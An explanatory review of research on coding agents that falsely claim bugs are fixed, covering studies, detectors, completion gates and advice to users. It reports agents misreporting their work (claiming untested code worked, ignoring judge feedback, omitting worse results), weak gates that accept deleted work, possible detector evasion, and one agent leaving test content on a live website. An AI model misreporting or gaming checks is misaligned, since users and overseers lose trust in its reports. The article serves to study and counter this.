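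Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which training could produce false claims without anyone deliberately rewarding them. Developers often give a whole run a single score at the end, so a false sentence in the report can be rewarded along with good work elsewhere in the run. Training tasks may also take so little effort that the model always does the work it reports. A model that has learned to finish the job would then behave the same as one that has learned to say it is finished, until the work took more effort.

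Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favor correct code and responses that emphasize completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They offer this as one possible reason why inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of developers' complaints, but that trend is weak evidence because complaints became rarer overall.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work. A grader would compare three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. All three would get the same score for the work but different scores for the report. The overcautious report matters because penalizing only false claims would reward agents for saying little.

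One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them had only the supporting code. An accurate correction would withdraw the claim for that place alone, since withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector of false claims might learn to evade it. They have not tested whether scoring reports separately would make agents more accurate without slowing their work.

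### Honest errors, groundless claims and contradicted claims

A false claim that a bug is fixed can be an *honest error*, where the agent ran a relevant check but got a misleading result; a *groundless claim*, where it never checked the code it delivered; or a *contradicted claim*, where it had already seen evidence that the claim was false. All three look the same to the user, and telling them apart requires the agent's records.

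An experiment in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) produced examples of the last two. Coding agents had to build new agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, or improve existing ones. They could test their work on a few visible examples before the researchers tested it on hidden ones. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with its actions, its files and the feedback it had received. Failure on the hidden examples did not by itself count against a report.

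| Final reports | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 42 | 19 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Claimed completion, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 that admitted a problem. Agents do sometimes report failure, so a claim of completion isn't just a fixed way of ending a message.

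Four of the six contradicted reports on new agents described code as working although its final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said that its final program for repairing software produced the required reports for both visible examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The last edit might have been harmless, so the program could have worked as described, but GPT-5.6 Sol had no basis for claiming to have seen it work.

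The other two contradicted feedback that the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the judge had scored both visible examples 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

Among the agents improving existing work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the version it delivered had done worse. GPT-5.5's error is easier to excuse. It described improvements it had really made in a later revision, but the benchmark had delivered an earlier one that scored higher, so the agent may have lost track of which version it was describing.

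Honest errors are common too. Eleven of the runs that built a new agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples, but the agents they built averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A coding agent that reported success based on the visible score would have had some evidence for it. The claim would have been less justified in one of the eleven runs, where the coding agent had written its program around phrases copied from the two visible examples.

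Ordinary bugs can also lead to honest errors. *Beyond Resolution Rates* describes 12 tasks that none of the agents solved, although people had rated them easy and each needed at most ten changes in a single file. The agents found the right file and made plausible changes, but they repaired the symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another. A test that checked only the symptom could pass after such a repair.

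### Why a second claim is harder to excuse

When an agent first claims that a bug is fixed, it may have good reason to trust its reading of the code. A failure report shows that this reading was wrong, or that the change never reached the program the user is running. If the agent then just rereads the code, makes another edit and announces a fix, it is relying on a method that has just failed on this bug. The user has also told it which symptom to check, so it could run that check or, if it can't, say that the new change is untested.

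The second claim can still be an honest error or a groundless claim, because the user's failure report was about the old code. If the agent has since changed something relevant, the report does not show that the new version fails. But if the agent resubmits the same code, as some Claude Code users complain it does, the report already contradicts the claim.

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. An agent's records show what information it received, but not whether it used that information when it wrote its reply. A failed test may be thousands of lines back in the conversation, or the software may have condensed it into a misleading summary. A claim that contradicts the records may therefore be careless rather than a lie. There would be stronger evidence of a lie if the agent wrote in its private reasoning that the bug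 remained and then told the user that it was gone.

Some agents keep failing after specific feedback because they can't solve the problem. In another part of the AgentSWE experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to ten existing programs. In eight runs, the feedback named a requirement that the program violated, and the delivered version still violated it. Nine runs used all five permitted submissions. An agent in that position could repeatedly make false claims while trying to do what the user asked.

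### Overconfidence without a wish to please

Agents may also claim fixes because they are bad at judging whether their own work succeeded. If a well-calibrated agent is 70% sure of each of 100 repairs, about 70 of them will work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that a coding task would succeed before the work, after it, and in an adversarial review after the work.

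Every agent overestimated its success. The true success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the paper's opening example, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 72% before any code existed, and raised it to 78% during the work when it judged that the coding agent had diagnosed the problem correctly. If Opus 4.5 had announced a fix on every task, 73% of its announcements would have been false, even if it had not been trying to please a user.

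In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 ran five times on each of 50 tasks and submitted a repair every time, but only 44% of the repairs passed the project's tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five repairs failed, which accounts for 95 of the 140 failures. A user who asked for another attempt at one of those bugs would probably have received another confident, wrong repair.

Gemini submitted a repair in only 70% of its runs but solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 44% for GPT-5. About 71% of its submitted repairs were therefore correct, so a submission from Gemini was better evidence of a fix than one from GPT-5. Submitting a repair is only roughly equivalent to claiming a fix, because an agent in a benchmark has little reason to withhold a repair that might pass.

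Poor calibration fits many first claims in debugging better than a wish to please does. The agent sees a plausible cause and a sensible edit, and overestimates the chance that they are right. Poor calibration could also explain some repeated claims, if the agent becomes confident again each time it finds a new theory. This explanation is compatible with the argument from rewards, because scoring only the finished repair doesn't train an agent to say that it is 40% sure.

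Overconfidence can explain why an agent is wrong about whether a bug is fixed, but it is a poor explanation for false statements about what the agent did. Whether a repair will work in the user's browser is a matter of judgment, while the agent's records show whether it ran the final version of a file. Many fix claims combine the two, as in "I tested the change and the bug is gone". An agent that never ran the test could have avoided the false claim about testing by checking its records.

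## Trials of ways to end the exchange

### Checking the report against the record

If an agent says it tested a change that it never ran, its own records show the error, so software could catch the false claim before the user relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a detector for this purpose, FaithDetector, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's complete report and the record of the session up to that point, but nothing that happened afterward. It then works in three steps:

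1. It picks out the statements in the report that the record could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each statement with the record, looking for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier cases, such as a test result that belongs to another version of the code.
3. It labels each statement faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant passages and its reasons.

The researchers tested it on claims from the work reports they had labelled. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

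FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the plain question scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, *precision* (P) is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. FaithDetector's precision of 90.93% and recall of 86.98% give an F1 of 88.91% for unfaithful claims, and its F1 for faithful claims is 97.21%. Faithful claims were about four times as common, and averaging the two scores equally keeps good results on them from hiding poor results on unfaithful claims.

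These rates imply that FaithDetector caught about 417 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 42 false alarms. The plain question caught about 287 and raised 78 false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the plain question did not. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, but the researchers accepted the claim.

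FaithDetector works from the record and has no access to the user's screen. If an agent edits the code behind a button and says the button works, FaithDetector can flag the claim because nothing in the record shows the button working. It would raise the same alarm if the button did work. If the agent ran a check that passed for the wrong reason, the record might seem to support the claim, and FaithDetector would then raise no alarm.

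An alarm could still improve the agent's message. For the plugin that hung at startup, Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported a successful start with a mock client and said that it had not checked startup in OpenCode. The plugin would still have hung, but the user would have known what to test. The researchers ran FaithDetector only on finished sessions, so they don't know whether an agent that received its alarms would report more accurately, or how much trouble the false alarms and delays would cause.

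### Rules that keep the agent from finishing

A *completion gate* is a rule that keeps an agent from ending its turn until a check passes. In Claude Code, users can set one up with a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever Claude is about to stop. The most common form, according to *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, runs the project's tests. If any fail, it blocks the stop and sends the output to Claude, which continues working.

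A small mistake in the script can let broken code through the gate. Anthropic passes the script a flag showing whether Claude is already continuing because of an earlier block, so that the script can avoid keeping Claude running forever. A sample script in besthub.dev's *Deep Dive into Claude Code Hooks* lets Claude stop whenever the flag is set, without running the tests. If the tests fail the first time, Claude makes another edit and can then stop even if the code is still broken.

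A check that runs only the project's existing tests lets the agent finish immediately if those tests passed while the bug was there.

Other weak checks pass when there is nothing to examine. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that GitHub counts a required check as satisfied when it reports "skipped". In *Bounded Loops* (2026), Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj examined their own published catalogue of automated agent tasks and found 47 gates that passed when the thing they were meant to check was missing. An agent could have satisfied them by deleting its work. One gate, written to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its list of known references, so it never examined citations in unfamiliar formats.

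A gate that relies on the agent's own answer is no better than the agent's claim. In the first version of the development process described in *IACDM* (2026), the agent marked each requirement as met, and the software checked only the marks. Later versions required certain files to exist or had a separate process confirm that an event had happened. A file with the right structure but the wrong content could still pass. A gate that rejects finished work is also harmful, because it leaves the agent stuck.

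The more times an agent retries a repair, the more likely a weak gate is to accept a failed one. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates and tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3%. If a gate accepts each failed repair with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of n failed repairs is 1 − 0.767ⁿ, which is 55% for three and 88% for eight. Successive repairs by the same agent resemble each other, so the real risk may grow more slowly. The researchers tested their own gates and did not test other agent systems.

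*SemaPLC* (2026), which generates code for industrial controllers, cancels every earlier passing result when the code changes and treats a success claim without a matching log entry as unchecked. These rules would catch an agent that tests one version and delivers another. In *StateAct* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary computer programs, a separate checker receives only the original request and access to the machine, so the agent's account of its work can't influence it.

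### Measured gains from checking

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of making agents check their work. They tested seven models on about 30 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from Python projects. Without extra checking, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

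| Method | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to check, in the agent's standing instructions | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 and 0.94 times |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03 and 0.93 times |
| Gate that rejects the agent's first attempt to finish (best version) | +6.0 | +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times for all rejecting gates |
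| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The rejecting gates in this experiment told the agent to continue whether or not its work was right, much like a user who answers every fix claim with "not done yet". After a rejection worded as a user's message, agents changed files in 86–96% of runs. This helped on average, probably because much of the work was wrong. The result is weak evidence about gates that instead run a specific test for a reported bug.

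Telling an agent to check again can also do damage. On one task, Kimi K2.7 Code responded by uploading test content to a live website and leaving it there. It failed the task, which it had passed without the extra check.

The separate reviewer started with an empty conversation, received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own tests but not edit the work. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the work complete. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax-M2.5 then corrected the pattern and passed. The reviewer reported a failure, as a user would, but also supplied a case that the agent could run.

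The reviewer also helped with visual work. On 18 tasks such as building a playable game, people compared results without knowing which method had produced them. The versions with a reviewer won more comparisons than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The only completion gate tested on these tasks, which asked the agent to recheck its work before finishing, had a margin of 2.7 points.

Even the best form of review left about 35% of the Terminal-Bench tasks unsolved. A reviewer that works in the agent's environment will also miss a bug that occurs only on the user's machine. Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks and did not measure whether the agents' final messages were accurate.

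### Guidance in the middle of a session

Checks at the end of a turn do nothing for an agent that has been going wrong for an hour. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system at Meta that intervenes while the agent is working. To design it, they read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes:

- specification drift, where the agent ignores instructions or makes changes that nobody requested
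- reasoning problems, mainly repeating the same action or edit without progress
- tool call failures, where the agent keeps making requests that its tools can't carry out

A language model found at least one of these problems in 29.2% of about 42,800 session records from five weeks of normal use. None of the classes covers false fix claims, but Wink might detect some rounds of the loop, because ignoring the user's feedback counts as specification drift and repeatedly editing the same file can count as the agent repeating itself.

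At regular intervals, a second model reads the record while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, it writes a short list of things to do and avoid, and the software adds the list to the conversation after the agent's next action. The user doesn't see the list. In one session, a developer had asked the agent to use a particular code-review tool, but the agent started reading the changes itself. Wink's list named the tool to call, and the agent called it.

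The agent recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 sessions with a single intervention and in 79.07% of the 5,360 sessions with several. For reasoning problems, the rates were 94.29% and 73.78%. A language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, counting a session as recovered if the problem stopped and the agent made clear progress. When the researchers checked some of its verdicts, 85.71% of the recoveries were real. At that precision, only about 78% of the single-intervention sessions can be reliably counted as recoveries, though the judge may have missed others.

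The recovery rates overstate what the guidance achieved. Sorting sessions by the number of interventions favors the single-intervention group, because a session where the first intervention failed would often receive another. Some agents also recovered before the guidance arrived, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

Comparisons with a control group give much smaller effects. In one trial, Wink's detector found problems in 18.61% of its checks when it gave no guidance and in 15.14% when it did. In a 15-day trial with half of the developers' traffic in each group, guidance reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2% and token use by 5.3%. The trial did not measure whether the code worked or whether the agents described it accurately.

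When agents failed to recover, the most common reason (37%) was that they ignored the guidance. Another 22% ended the task too early.

Wink is poorly suited to the loop because each round can look normal. The agent reads the relevant file, makes a sensible edit and announces a fix, and the record shows no problem until the user objects. A detector could look for a second failure report about the same bug and tell the agent to run the user's steps before editing again. Nanda and colleagues did not try this, and they say Wink's effect on problems outside their three classes is unknown.

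### Bringing in what the user sees

Unlike the other remedies, Cursor's Debug Mode has the user trigger the bug while the program records what happens. Slepak writes that if the user says the bug is still there, the agent adds more logging and the user triggers it again. Each report that the bug remains then produces new evidence, whereas in an ordinary session the agent might go straight to another edit.

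Cursor recommends the mode for timing faults, memory leaks, regressions, and bugs that the user can reproduce but not explain. It is less useful for bugs that only a customer encounters or that appear once a month. Logs record what the program did but not how the result looked. They also cover only the places where the agent put them, so the first set may show nothing unusual if the cause is elsewhere.

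According to Slepak, Debug Mode reliably fixes bugs that the best models previously couldn't fix, often by changing two or three lines. The announcement gives no success rates, and no independent controlled test seems to be available. Users' success stories are weak evidence, because an agent that fixes a bug after the user switches modes might have fixed it on the next ordinary attempt. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared an agent that had an interactive Python debugger with one that used the command line. A single run of each misleadingly suggested that the debugger solved bugs the command line couldn't.

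Experiments on giving agents runtime information in general have had mixed results. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026), a tool that showed an agent the running program's state raised the rate of solved bugs by 7.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.2% with GPT-4o. Newer models may need less help. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested how well agents locate faults, and two current models gained only 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points from being able to run the program and use a debugger. Encouraging them to use the debugger added at most another 0.6 points.

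The agents in these experiments could run the faulty program themselves. Debug Mode may be more valuable when only the user can trigger the bug, but testing that would require human participants, with some bugs assigned to Debug Mode and others to an ordinary session.

### Common advice to users

Users are often told to stop after two or three failed fixes. Later attempts have succeeded less often in measurements, which supports the general idea, but the exact number is a rule of thumb because the popular graph behind it shows an old model's results on short exercises. Starting a new session, the usual next step, has helped some models and made little difference to others.

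Another suggestion is to ask the agent for several competing explanations before allowing an edit. Support for this comes mainly from practice. Slepak says that Cursor modeled its Debug Mode on the habits of its own best debuggers. *Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026) recommends a bug-fixing sequence that places hypotheses between the reproduction steps and the failing test, but does not evaluate the sequence. Asking for explanations should help most when the agent has settled on a wrong cause, if the user also asks what observation would rule out each one.

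Cursor also suggests giving a hard bug to several models at once, because they sometimes find different things, but it gives no figures. Retrying with the same model does not always work, since GPT-5 failed on some bugs in all five attempts.

Demanding a failing test first has more experimental support. Agents that had to reproduce a bug, and could stop if it was gone, made fewer needless edits. Tests that reproduce a bug have also helped agents diagnose the cause. A general request to check the work is much weaker. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adding one to the user's message raised the score by 1.2 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.1 on the other. Users would probably do better to ask for a specific check, such as running the reproduction steps on both the old and new code.

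When an agent says a bug is fixed, Yang and colleagues recommend asking which version it checked, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. They drew these questions from their cases and have not tested whether asking them changes which claims users accept.

The advice to revert a failed change before trying again has partial support. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents fixed far fewer bugs when another model's failed patch was still in the code, but nobody had told the agents that the patch had failed. Reverting can also discard a repair that was nearly right.

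A user can revert the code but keep a record of the attempt. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, retries with such a record succeeded somewhat more often than retries without one, although the difference could be due to chance.
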